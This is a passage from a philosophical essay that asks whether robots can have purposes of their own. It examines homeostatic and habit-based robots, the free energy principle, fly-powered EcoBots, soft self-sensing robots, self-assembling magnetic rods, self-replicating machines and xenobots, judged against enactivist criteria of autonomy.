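The robot only partly resembles an adaptive system. An adaptive system responds before it reaches the limit of its viability, but the robot's connections change only after a neuron has left its bounds. Leaving the bounds could count as a warning, like heat on the skin, only if there were a real limit further out, and the simulation doesn't contain one.

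Froese and Ziemke deny that robots of this kind engage in sense-making, because the bounds come from outside the robot, which makes the connection between stable neurons and successful behaviour "largely arbitrary". A network could always evolve whose neurons return to acceptable firing rates while the robot goes on avoiding the light. A robot that sat still in the dark with all its neurons firing at 0.5 would have perfect internal stability. Froese and Ziemke think better designs can reduce this problem but never remove it. Neuroscientists face the same problem in living circuits. Stolting and Beer (2025), in *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*, point out that a circuit that produces behaviour often has to meet stricter requirements than a reasonable level of activity.

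Animals have that gap too, so it can't be what disqualifies the robot. Neurons in our brains also adjust their inputs to keep their firing rates within limits, as Gina Turrigiano and her colleagues found in 1998, but a return to those limits doesn't guarantee that a person has stopped walking into doors.

A better reason is that Di Paolo chose the bounds. A living neuron can die if it fires too hard for too long, but a simulated one can fire at 0.95 forever without damage. Di Paolo could have treated only extreme firing rates as stable and evolved robots to match, and those robots would have been no worse off. The bounds therefore fail the reversal test, as a thermostat's dial does.

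Di Paolo claims no more than this for such robots. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) distinguish a model of something, which helps to explain it, from an instantiation, which is a real case of it. They hold that a system whose identity a designer has fully specified can follow only the laws contained in its design, however flexibly it behaves, so its goals remain the designer's. There is still a reason to study adaptation apart from metabolism. Froese and Ziemke cite Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno's argument that whatever regulates a living system must be partly separate from the metabolism it regulates, since otherwise it could not act on that metabolism.

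### Habits that keep themselves going

Di Paolo and Iizuka also allow for autonomy without metabolism. They define autonomy by organisational closure and precariousness, and word the definition so that things other than living cells could meet it. Di Paolo had already suggested habits as a candidate in 2003, when he proposed giving robots the means of "acquiring a way of life, that is, with habits".

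Someone who smokes with their morning coffee strengthens the habit each time, which makes the next cigarette more likely. If they stop for long enough, the habit dies out. Enactive theorists see the same circular dependence here as in a cell. The habit depends on how the person's nerves, muscles and surroundings are arranged, and that arrangement comes to depend on the person continuing to perform the habit. These theorists say an agent has *sensorimotor autonomy* when its patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves in this way. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) gives habits the role in behaviour that the self-producing cell has in biology.

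Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran turned the idea into a working model in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (2014). They built it up in these steps:

1. Take every possible combination of sensor readings and motor settings, and treat each combination as a point in a space. A robot's behaviour is then a path through this space.
2. Add a rule that fixes, for each point, what the motors do next. Egbert and Barandiaran call this rule a *sensorimotor medium*.
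3. Let the rule change depending on where the robot has been, which makes the medium *deformable*. The changes may be permanent, or the medium may tend to spring back to its earlier shape.
4. Make the changes favour repetition, so that each trip along a path makes similar trips more likely. The medium is now *iterant*.

They compare the result to a river's drainage basin, which channels the water that carves it. In the model, many nodes each record how the robot moved through one region of the space. A node gains influence while the robot passes near it and loses influence the rest of the time.

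Only some paths survive under such a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each trip adds 6 units to a path's strength and every minute takes 1 away. A loop that the robot completes every 4 minutes gains 2 units each time, while one that takes 10 minutes loses 4 and eventually disappears. To survive, a path must also lead back to its own beginning, which depends on the robot's body and surroundings as well as on the medium.

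Egbert and Barandiaran connected the medium to the sensors and motors of a simulated robot. Under certain conditions, the robot formed self-sustaining patterns of movement, which differed with its surroundings. A 2022 follow-up, *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, compared a robot that sees with one that hears. Each sense allowed its own family of habits, which resembled one another more than they resembled the other robot's habits. The robots had no task, score or target, so if their habits had norms, those norms were not copied from a task that somebody wanted done.

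But if a habit is judged only by whether it maintains itself, smoking can't count as a bad habit as long as it persists. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019), in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, reply that habits depend on one another and together make up a way of life that can thrive or fail. On their account, a bad habit is good for itself but seriously harms the person by overruling other habits that the situation calls for. This is a sensible account of addiction, but it measures harm by a person's well-being, and we need some other reason to think that a robot has any well-being.

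### The free energy principle

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) propose that robot designers aim for sensorimotor autonomy, partly because making a robot that produces its own body has proved so hard. A robot with habits would find situations good or bad depending on whether they helped sustain those habits. Kiverstein and colleagues describe such robots mathematically using the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

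The principle starts from the observation that a living thing stays within a small part of the range of states it could be in. A fish is nearly always in water. Its *surprise* at a sensory reading s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of that reading for a fish. If water has a probability of 0.99 and dry air 0.001, the surprise is 0.01 for water and 6.9 for air. (The word refers only to improbability, not to how the fish feels.) No animal could calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider everything in the world that might have caused the reading. Free energy is easier to work with:

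free energy = surprise + mismatch

The mismatch measures how far the animal's internal states are from the best estimate of what caused the reading. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. An animal that keeps its free energy low therefore also keeps its surprise low. The animal can keep its free energy low by adjusting its internal states or by acting, as a fish does when it flops back into the water.

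Active inference does not by itself show that a system has purposes, because pendulums do it too. Two pendulums that hang from the same beam gradually fall into step, and each can be described mathematically as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. They reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that choose among sequences of actions by comparing the free energy they expect from each. This method favours both reaching preferred outcomes and gaining information. Tschantz and others have simulated a bacterium that learned to swim towards food in this way.

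Some enactive theorists reject the alliance. Di Paolo and others object that organisms keep turning into something new, as a caterpillar does, whereas a system that returns to a steady state retains no trace of its history. Miguel Aguilera and others argue that the mathematics holds only if a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically, while an agent is supposed to do the regulating. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that some systems keep approaching stable states without ever settling in one, and that these might have the right kind of history. They acknowledge that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet built the models that would show this.

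Even a successful model would not have goals of its own, because in a simulation somebody chooses the preferred outcomes. Kiverstein and colleagues note that most modellers also specify in advance the actions to choose from. They want the principle to describe a system whose habits already supply meaning, and don't expect the principle to supply it by itself.

### Error without a designer

A robot's habits can give it purposes only if the robot can get something wrong by its own standards. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* (2025), Barandiaran and Rama explain how this could happen without appealing to natural selection. On their account, patterns of movement and goals depend on one another, and an error is a failure of coordination among them. Reaching for a cup, for example, only works as part of drinking if a grasp follows.

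Their main example is a mistake that babies make towards the end of their first year. An adult hides a toy several times in place A, and the baby finds it there each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches, but the baby still reaches for A. According to Barandiaran and Rama, the reach no longer fits the goal it was serving, so we can call it a mistake without asking what an experimenter wanted or whether the baby's survival was in danger.

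This is an advantage over theories that tie every norm to staying alive, which have trouble with toys. But it may also attribute norms to too many systems. When π0.5 opens and shuts an empty drawer, its movements also fail to fit together. The enactive theorist can exclude π0.5 because its network's connections are fixed, so opening the drawer does nothing to sustain the pattern of opening drawers. A robot with Egbert and Barandiaran's medium would be much harder to exclude.

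### What a habit has to lose

Froese and Ziemke describe the existence of ordinary robots as "indifferent permanence", and a robot with habits has a body as durable as any other robot's. If it loses a habit, it forms another or stands still, but either way only the habit is lost and the robot still exists.

Kiverstein and colleagues would say that this is enough. A habit is precarious because it dies out if the agent doesn't perform it, and the agent's way of behaving is at stake, not its body. The same is true of human habits, since people who quit smoking survive the loss of the habit and are usually better off without it.

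The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that only bodily survival can set a norm. But a machine's habit is precarious in an odd way. A bacterium decays when its activity stops, whereas a robot's habit decays only while the robot's program is running and the robot is doing something else. If the owner switches the robot off, the habit stays in memory unchanged, perhaps for years. The habit fades because of an instruction in the program, which a programmer could delete without disturbing a habit that the robot was already repeating.

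Being precarious and self-sustaining may not be enough anyway. A path across a field lasts because people walk on it, people walk on it because it is there, and grass covers it if they stop. Nobody thinks the path has an interest in walkers. Like the candle flame, the path lacks adaptivity, and the habits in the model seem to lack it too. Egbert and Barandiaran's medium strengthens whatever the robot repeats, but nothing in its definition makes the robot detect a fading habit and practise it.

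The smoker also differs from the robot in being alive. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that metabolism makes such values possible without determining what they are. If so, habits could explain why a living creature, such as the salmon, has purposes that don't help it survive, but it wouldn't follow that a machine could have purposes from habits alone. Di Paolo and Iizuka think it may one day be possible to build an autonomous system that does not fully produce itself.

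| Question | Di Paolo's robot | Robot with self-sustaining habits |
|---|---|---|
| What makes and replaces its parts? | The programmer and the evolutionary algorithm; the robot changes only the strength of its connections | The programmer supplies the body and the medium; the robot's movements form and renew its habits |
| Does it still exist as the same thing when it stops? | Yes | Yes; a habit fades if the robot runs without repeating it, but not while the robot is off |
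| Where does its standard of success come from? | Di Paolo chose the bounds and selected for approaching lights | Nobody sets a task; a habit succeeds by continuing, under a rule that the programmers wrote |
| Does it regulate itself against limits set by its own organisation? | It regulates itself, but against limits set from outside | Repetition strengthens a habit, but the robot does not act to save one that is fading |

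Neither robot needs energy. A simulated robot can circle a light forever without eating, so its habits never conflict with a need for food, and it can't harm itself by keeping a bad habit.

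## Robots that find their own energy

Unlike a simulated robot, EcoBot-II needed food. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues built it in Bristol to run on dead flies, as they describe in *Energetically autonomous robots* (2006). It was a lightweight plastic disc, 27 centimetres across, with two motors underneath and eight fuel cells round the rim. It could move towards a light, take the temperature and send the reading by radio. If robots lack purposes because they lack a metabolism, a robot with something like a stomach is an obvious case to examine.

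### How EcoBot-II ran on flies

A microbial fuel cell has two compartments separated by a membrane. One contains bacteria, which in EcoBot-II came from a sewage works. As the bacteria break down food, they release electrons and hydrogen ions. Some of them sit on an electrode and pass electrons straight to it, while others give off substances such as sulphide that carry the electrons there. The electrons flow through a circuit to an electrode in the other compartment, and this current powers the robot. The hydrogen ions cross the membrane into that compartment, where they combine with the electrons and oxygen from the air to form water.

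Earlier robots of this kind needed refined sugar and added chemicals that ran out, but EcoBot-II could use raw food and ordinary air. When Melhuish and colleagues timed it over 50 centimetres, it took about 15 hours on sugar, nearly 8 on rotten peach and just over 6 on flies.

Each fuel cell produced about 20 microwatts on average, so the eight together supplied less than a hundredth of the power a small indicator light uses. The robot couldn't run its motors continuously on this. It stored charge until it had enough for a short burst, moved a centimetre or two, sent a temperature reading, and waited again. Melhuish and colleagues call this "pulsed behaviour". They point out that doing nothing becomes an important option for such a robot, because waiting lets it store enough energy for actions it couldn't otherwise perform.

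In the longest runs, the robot started with one fly in each of its eight fuel cells. It ran for 11 days on average and covered about 2 metres. The researchers report a move roughly every 14 minutes, but their count of 150 moves in 264 hours works out at one every hour and three quarters. The flies contained about 700 joules, of which the robot used 9.5, roughly enough to lift it a metre and a quarter off the floor.

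Melhuish and colleagues set two conditions for energetic autonomy. The robot must get its energy from its surroundings, and its tasks must take more energy in total than it had when it started. EcoBot-II did not meet them, because people fed it flies and it stopped when it had used them up. People also had to wet its electrodes with artificial seawater.

Its successors came closer. EcoBot-III had 48 fuel cells, according to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, and its builders designed it to collect its own food and water. According to Scientific American, it also got rid of waste that would otherwise have poisoned the microbes. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) report in *EcoBot-III* that the robot ran on sludge for seven days, until a mechanical failure required human help.

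*Row-bot* (Ieropoulos, 2015) presents a later design that swims like a water beetle and has a single fuel cell for a stomach. The robot takes in a mouthful of dirty water, digests it for three minutes, and expels it while rowing to the next mouthful. IEEE Spectrum reports that each cycle uses 1.8 joules, moves the robot 20 centimetres and leaves about 1 joule to spare. On these figures it could keep feeding itself as long as the water was dirty enough, although element14 Community reports that its designers still had to integrate the subsystems.

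### Fuel and building material

The machine itself still has no metabolism. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, in *EcoBot-II*, describe the robot as an artificial agent with a "natural metabolism", but that metabolism belongs to the microbes. They also call the arrangement "a primitive form of artificial symbiosis", in which the robot houses the microbes and the microbes supply it with electricity. Froese and Ziemke allow that EcoBot-II is slightly more precarious than a robot that recharges at a socket, because it depends on living things that can die. But they hold that the need to keep its energy level up still comes from outside, since the robot's own activity does not produce the thing that needs the energy.

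Energetic autonomy doesn't require digestion. Melhuish and colleagues count NASA's Mars rover Spirit, which ran on solar panels, as an example. If Spirit had no metabolism, then meeting their two conditions isn't enough to have a metabolism.

These robots do not construct themselves. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, distinguish the processes by which a system continually produces itself from those by which it manages its exchanges with its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism makes its enzymes and membrane, while its pumps and its swimming bring in what the metabolism needs. Apart from what went on inside its microbes, EcoBot-II had only the second kind of process. Some of the fly's atoms went into new bacteria, but none went into the robot's wheels. Self-production matters when parts fail. More sludge could not have repaired the mechanical fault that stopped EcoBot-III,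 whereas a bacterium uses its food to replace a worn-out pump.

*Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of aphids, is close to the opposite of EcoBot-III. Its host supplies nearly everything it needs in surroundings that hardly change, so it has lost most of its ability to respond to them. Barandiaran and Moreno regard it as alive but not as an adaptive agent. EcoBot-III behaves more like an animal because it looks for food, but on the enactive view only *Buchnera* of the two could have a purpose of its own, because only *Buchnera* builds itself.

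Froese and Ziemke complicate their verdict by considering an EcoBot that found all its own food. The robot's foraging would feed the microbes and the microbes would power the foraging, so neither process could exist without the other, and both would end if the surroundings became too poor. Froese and Ziemke think that the pattern of activity the robot and its surroundings keep up between them could be constitutively autonomous, though the robot itself would not be. They suggest that engineers could enrich this pattern by letting the condition of the microbes affect the robot's controller.

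This seems too generous, because a robot vacuum cleaner's driving and charging also depend on each other. The microbes make some difference, because a colony that has starved to death won't recover when somebody feeds it. But the owner can replace it with fresh sludge, and neither foraging nor digestion makes the wheels and electrodes that both rely on.

### Switching off

Froese and Ziemke repeatedly say that a robot remains the same system whether it is on or off, while a living being that stops operating stops being a living being. This contrast is probably the most intuitive part of the case against robots, but it is false as a general claim about organisms.

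Tardigrades, eight-legged animals mostly under a millimetre long, survive drought by shrivelling into a dry, barrel-shaped state with little or no detectable metabolism. They can revive years later when wetted. Bacterial spores can stay dormant much longer. The clearest case is the human embryo, which clinics store in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, where chemical reactions practically stop. In 2025 a boy was born from an embryo that had been frozen since 1994. It was still the same embryo when it was thawed, despite three decades of inactivity.

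A defender might say that dormant organisms have only slowed down. That may be true of some spores, but not of an embryo in liquid nitrogen. A more promising reply is that dormancy is itself a form of self-maintenance. A starving *Bacillus* takes hours to build a tough coat around a copy of its DNA, and a robot does nothing like that when it is switched off. But embryos don't freeze themselves. Technicians soak them in antifreeze and put them in the tank, and the embryos contribute no more to this than a robot does to being unplugged.

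Another possible reply is that a frozen embryo isn't alive until it thaws. This sounds less strange given Barandiaran and Moreno's distinction between things like crystals, which last without any supply of energy once formed, and things like whirlpools, which last only while matter and energy flow through them. They class living things with whirlpools. The embryo could then persist as a crystal does while frozen and as a whirlpool does before and after. But if one individual can exist in both ways, then Jonas was wrong to claim that a living thing's existence consists in continual activity.

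The premise should therefore say that a system is precarious if it would soon fall apart without its own activity *in the conditions in which it normally operates*. Freezing and drying remove those conditions. A warm, wet embryo whose chemistry stopped would be beyond rescue within a day or so, whereas a robot can stand idle for years in the room where it usually works. The new wording covers all the dormant organisms and still excludes the vacuum cleaner.

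The word "soon" makes this a difference of degree, though, because robots decay too. Rubber degrades, and a lithium battery left empty for long enough may never take a charge again. The more important difference is how activity affects the decay. A person who spends weeks in bed loses muscle, and a cell that stops making proteins can't replace the ones that wear out. Running a robot usually wears out its parts, so most of them last longest if nobody uses it. Switching a robot off therefore mainly shows that it doesn't renew its own parts, which we could have learned by asking who makes them.

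The off switch also does not show that a robot lacks purposes while it is running. The boy born in 2025 from a frozen embryo has as many purposes as any other child, although someone could have kept the embryo frozen for another thirty years.

### Giving a robot something to lose

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making robots easier to damage, although engineers usually try to make them tougher. Man and Damasio wanted to give robots soft bodies full of sensors, so that a robot could learn about its own condition, as well as about the world, from a squeeze or a tear. Such a robot would have to keep its body within safe limits, and they thought this might give it a source of motivation and something equivalent to feelings.

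Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, takes up an earlier challenge to AI research, the question "Whose goals?" Sims imagines a machine that recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but can't avoid being damaged by one. It does the task its designers set, but it lacks what Sims calls self-concern, a tendency to bring about states in which it can keep maintaining itself.

A soft body improves on a penalty in a reward formula, because a torn skin is a real loss whatever number the program assigns to it. A soft robot that sought out sharp edges would soon ruin itself, so its caution would pass the reversal test that a thermostat's setting fails.

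Engineers have since built parts of what Man and Damasio proposed. In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a neural network that sorted pictures of digits and clothes. Recognising a picture could speed up or slow down the network's own learning, so correct answers helped it regulate that learning. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the correct labels kept changing. But the experimenters had decided which pictures would help or harm the network, and slow learning did not threaten its existence.

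A soft four-legged robot from Cornell University, also from 2022, is closer to the original proposal. Light travelling through fibres in its body reveals where something has cut it. When the engineers punctured one of its legs, the robot detected the damage and changed the way it walked, and the material closed each cut in about a minute. The apparent healing is a property of the polymer, which rejoins at room temperature, presumably even with the power off, and the robot adds no new material.

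| Question | EcoBot-III | Cornell's soft robot |
|---|---|---|
| What makes and replaces its parts? | People make and mend the machine; the microbes make more microbes | People make it; its skin can rejoin but not grow |
| Does it still exist as the same thing when it stops? | The machine does, but its microbes eventually die | Yes |
| Where does its standard of success come from? | Its builders, who wanted a robot that feeds itself | Its builders, who wanted a robot that keeps walking |
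| Does it regulate itself against limits set by its own organisation? | It feeds and removes waste to suit its microbes, whose limits are their own | It responds to real damage, but does not make the body that it protects |

Something is precarious if it has to act to keep existing, which is different from being fragile. A wine glass is fragile, but it doesn't have to do anything to stay in one piece. Neither does a soft robot, which would last longest in a padded box. A mouse kept in a padded box would starve, because it has to find food and eat to stay alive.

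An engineer could build a robot that has to act to keep existing, such as a vacuum cleaner with a device that melts its circuits on any day when it fails to clean a room. Few people would conclude that the device made the vacuum cleaner care about clean floors. An enactive theorist can explain this by noting that somebody added the device and could remove it, leaving the same vacuum cleaner out of danger. Nobody can remove a bacterium's need for energy in this way, because the bacterium consists of the reactions that need the energy.

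Froese and Ziemke similarly argue that a machine that keeps certain quantities within limits protects only those quantities, not the mechanism that regulates them. A self-producing system maintains that mechanism too. A soft robot might protect its skin very well, for example, but this would not keep its processor from failing. Sims also holds that self-concern requires more than vulnerability, including self-production and parts that share a common fate to some degree.

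Something can be precarious without rebuilding itself. A mature human red blood cell has no nucleus and no ribosomes, so it cannot make new proteins. But for about four months it constantly breaks down sugar to run the pumps that stop it from swelling and bursting. The danger of bursting comes from the cell's own make-up, although the bone marrow produced the cell much as a factory produces a robot. Engineers could perhaps build a machine that also had to keep working in order to exist. It would still lack constitutive autonomy, because it would sustain an identity that something else had generated.

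## Robots that grow and copy themselves: magnetic rods and frog cells

A mature red blood cell has to keep working to survive, but bone marrow made it. To be constitutively autonomous, a robot would have to make itself as well as work to survive. Two research groups have tried something like this with different materials. One, at Columbia University, made rods that join into larger robots, which take in more rods and drop rods that fail. The other, at Tufts University and the University of Vermont, made frog cells into tiny swimming bodies that can push loose cells together into new swimming bodies.

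### Rods that join into larger robots

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, call their rod a Truss Link. It weighs 280 grams, and two motors can stretch it from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnetic ball at each end turns freely to attract any magnet that comes near, so rods can join at almost any angle. A rod lets go by pulling the ball back inside its casing. Each rod has batteries and a small computer with a wifi connection, and its materials cost more than $200.

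Wyder and colleagues set two conditions for "robot metabolism". A robot must grow without physical help, except from robots made of the same components. It may take in only energy and material, and the material has to come as robots or robot parts. Their main experiment went through four stages on a carpeted ramp:

1. Six separate rods formed a triangle and a three-pointed star.
2. The triangle and the star joined into a flat diamond with a tail.
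3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against a cylinder and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
4. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh rod and used it as a walking stick.

A single rod can only crawl forwards and backwards, while a triangle can go round obstacles and a tetrahedron can topple itself onto them. Wyder and colleagues report that the walking stick made the tetrahedron 66.5 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope.

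| Form | Distance per step | Time per step | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rod | 5.8 cm | 36 s | 9.7 cm a minute |
| Triangle | 1.4 cm | 36 s | 2.3 cm a minute |
| Tetrahedron | 6.6 cm | 36 s | 10.9 cm a minute |
| Tetrahedron with walking stick | 4.8 cm | 16 s | 18.2 cm a minute |

With the walking stick, each step was shorter but took less than half the time. Growth didn't always help, since a triangle moved about a quarter as fast as a single rod. The figures leave out the times when a robot got stuck.

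A person at a keyboard steered the rods throughout, sometimes by starting a movement the team had programmed in advance. The definition of robot metabolism allows this because it rules out only physical help. Folding the diamond into a tetrahedron was the hardest part. Over 37 attempts, the team moved the cylinder and flattened the carpet while the operator learned to control the rods. The sixth attempt after the last adjustment succeeded. In another experiment, a finished tetrahedron reached down through a slot with its walking stick and lifted a triangle and a star into shape. With the final set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts.

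To find out what the rods would do without an operator, the team simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes with random commands. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of the runs, but the tetrahedron never appeared. Wyder and colleagues argue that it would with enough time, so the rods could "grow" even by acting randomly. That may be true, but a person trying to make a tetrahedron needed dozens of attempts, so forming one at random could take an extremely long time.

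The robot could also replace a part. A tetrahedron attached itself to a new rod and dropped its old walking stick, which rolled away. It then toppled over twice to get into position, and after about six minutes it was walking with the new rod.

### Assembling and producing

This tetrahedron took in new material and used it to replace a part of its body, which EcoBot-III and the soft robot from Cornell could not do. But the new part already had motors, magnets, batteries and a computer, so the tetrahedron only had to attach it.

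Wyder and colleagues compare their small set of parts with the 20 or so amino acids from which living things build their proteins, but the comparison overstates the similarity. *E. coli* can make all 20 amino acids from sugar and simple salts, and it turns them into enzymes that do things no amino acid can do. Someone who eats chicken breaks down the chicken's proteins and builds human ones. A rod, by contrast, doesn't change when the tetrahedron takes it in, so the process is more like a transplant than like eating.

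Cells assemble things too, and no cell makes its own carbon atoms, so perhaps production is only assembly from smaller pieces. Even then, a cell makes the enzymes and ribosomes that do its assembling, while the tetrahedron can't make the motors and magnets it assembles with. That difference matters more than the size of the pieces, and it is why Rubin and colleagues require the circle of production to include whatever does the making.

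### Von Neumann's machine and the missing parts

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. He imagined it in a stockroom of loose parts of perhaps eight kinds. The obvious difficulty is that a machine that follows a plan has to give its copy a plan too. If the plan had to describe everything in the copy, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on. Von Neumann avoided this by using the plan twice:

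1. A constructor reads the plan and builds the machine it describes.
2. A copier duplicates the plan without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the constructor and the copier in turn, then puts the new plan into the new machine.

The plan has to describe the constructor, the copier and the controller, but it doesn't have to describe itself. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their daughter cells, although biologists only worked this out later.

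Von Neumann's machine only puts finished parts together, as the rods do. He admitted that by taking the parts for granted he had thrown away half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half. Engineers who have taken up this other half often ask what share of its own parts a machine can make:

share = parts the machine can make ÷ parts it contains

(They call this share "closure", but it is not the same as organisational closure.)

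RepRap is a 3D printer that prints plastic parts for more RepRaps. Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath in 2005. The second model, Mendel, could print about 48 per cent of its parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. It had hundreds of those, so the share is much lower if we include them. By weight, printed plastic made up roughly 1 of the machine's 7 kilograms, or about 14 per cent. Mendel could not print any of the motors, heater or electronics that do the printing. A person also had to put the new printer together.

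The last few per cent, the parts a machine can't make itself, matter most to anyone who wants machines to multiply. As an invented example, suppose a factory on the Moon weighs 100 tonnes and a rocket brings 10 tonnes of the parts the factory can't make.

| Share the factory makes | Parts from Earth per copy | Copies from one delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10 tonnes | 1 |
| 99 per cent | 1 tonne | 10 |
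| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 tonnes | 100 |
| 100 per cent | None | No limit from this cause |

Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the number of copies tenfold, just as going from 90 to 99 per cent does. The missing parts also tend to be the hardest to make. The NASA team that designed a self-copying lunar factory in 1980 thought it might be more practical to send computer chips from Earth, and called such parts "vitamins".

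The name "vitamins" is a good one, because human beings also need things their bodies cannot make, including vitamin C and nine of the amino acids in our proteins. If constitutive autonomy required a system to make all of its own parts, we would not have it. Which parts a system makes matters more than what share it makes. A printer that made its own motors and electronics but needed bolts from a shop would be closer to an organism than one that printed 99 per cent of its weight in plastic but needed somebody to supply the motors.

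### Frog cells that gather frog cells

Xenobots are named after *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) designed the early ones with an evolutionary algorithm, described in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*. The algorithm started with random simulated bodies made of passive blocks, representing skin, and contracting blocks, representing heart muscle, and it favoured bodies that travelled far. After 100 runs, the team discarded designs that stopped working when the muscle's timing varied and designs that would be too hard to build.

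They then built one of the remaining designs by sandwiching heart tissue between layers of embryonic skin and carving the result with forceps and a hot wire. Six xenobots of this design moved in the direction the simulation predicted, and they travelled much less far when the researchers turned them upside down. Xenobots could live for days or weeks without food. According to *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, a 2025 review, when researchers cut xenobots about halfway through, the xenobots closed the wound within 15 minutes.

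The next xenobots were made without muscle, and most without carving. Tissue from the top of a young frog embryo, left in salty water, forms a ball of about 3,000 cells and grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that it uses to swim. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues put 12 of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some loose cells into piles. A pile of at least 50 cells could stick together and develop over five days into another swimming ball. No new balls formed in dishes that contained only loose cells.

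The process soon stopped because each generation produced fewer and smaller offspring. Four of five trials reached one generation and the fifth reached two. An evolutionary algorithm then found a better shape, roughly a thick C, which collects loose cells in its opening. When the researchers carved xenobots into this shape, three trials reached two, three and four generations, although a fungus ended the two-generation trial early. The offspring of the C-shaped xenobots were still balls.

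People did much of the work between generations. They removed the offspring after 20 hours, raised them in a clean dish for five or six days, chose the 12 largest, and put those among loose cells from more frog embryos.

Kriegman and colleagues could not identify anything in a xenobot that corresponds to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller or plan. A parent xenobot gives its offspring no material or genes, since both come from the embryos that supplied the loose cells. It only pushes those cells together, and they then stick to one another and grow cilia without its help. Xenobots therefore assemble their offspring, as the operator's rods assemble a tetrahedron, but the cells they assemble can already produce and maintain themselves.

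In the early twentieth century, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll contrasted two ways of coming into being. A watchmaker builds a watch from the outside in, making the parts separately and adding them to a frame. A newt grows outwards from a single cell, which divides and forms the buds of its organs. The rods clearly belong with the watch, but xenobot offspring combine both processes, since they come together from separate cells and then develop.

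Some natural organisms do too. When the amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* starve, thousands of them crawl together and form a single slug-like body. The contrast also doesn't settle whether a thing produces itself, since a cell that chemists assembled from the outside in might still produce itself.

Researchers have since made similar bodies from other cells. *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (2023) describes bodies that build themselves from adult human windpipe cells. In *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks* (2026), Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues placed future nerve cells inside frog tissue just before it closed into a ball. The cells grew into active neurons, and the resulting "neurobots" moved in more complex ways than xenobots without neurons. They still lived only nine or ten days, because they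 ate nothing and used up the yolk their cells had inherited from the egg.

### Whose purposes does a xenobot have?

The designers had purposes. A xenobot from 2020 has heart muscle in a particular place because the team wanted it to move. If it lies upside down and hardly moves, the team is disappointed, but the xenobot is no worse off and might even use less of its yolk.

However, the designers disagree about what they made. According to a table in *Biological Robots*, Sam Kriegman uses "xenobot" as a synonym for "reconfigurable organism", Michael Levin defines it as a proto-organism, and Douglas Blackiston avoids the word. In the same article, Kriegman also calls xenobots robots. A proto-organism might have some purposes of its own, whereas a robot's purposes would ordinarily be those of its makers.

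The frog cells are an easier case because each one makes its own proteins and membrane. If self-production gives anything a purpose, it gives one to these cells, and they would have had it in a tadpole too.

It is harder to say whether the whole xenobot has purposes. When somebody cuts it, cells move towards the wound and the edges contract, which is more than the Cornell robot's polymer does. Its cells also depend on one another. Fotowat and colleagues describe some that regulate salts for the whole skin and others that release serotonin, which probably makes their neighbours' cilia beat faster. This dependence looks like the beginning of what Mossio and Bich call closure of constraints.

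There is little evidence that a xenobot as a whole is adaptive, because nothing in these experiments shows one detecting that its yolk is running low and doing something about it. Its failure to eat does not settle the matter, because adult mayflies don't eat either. Xenobots also seem to lack the settled course of development that tadpoles have. Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, found that gene activity varies more between uncarved xenobots than between embryos of the same age.

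Making copies is probably not one of the xenobots' purposes, although it is the most lifelike thing they do. They push loose cells into piles as a side effect of swimming, and they pile up debris in the same way. A xenobot that scattered loose cells instead of gathering them would live just as long. A salmon that didn't spawn would also live just as long, but natural selection shaped salmon to spawn, whereas nothing selected the ball-shaped xenobots for gathering cells. The C shape did come from a kind of selection, but it took place in a computer and for a score that the researchers chose.

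| Question | Tetrahedron of rods | Xenobot |
|---|---|---|
| What makes and replaces its parts? | People make the rods; the tetrahedron can exchange one under an operator's control | Frog embryos supplied the cells, which make their own proteins and membranes |
| Does it still exist as the same thing when it stops? | Yes | No; in the dish where it normally lives, it would soon decay |
| Where does its standard of success come from? | The team and the operator | The team, for how it moves; its cells' own metabolism, for staying alive |
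| Does it regulate itself against limits set by its own organisation? | A rod lets go when its battery runs low, at a level the team chose | It closes wounds but does not look for food |

### Robots made of living parts

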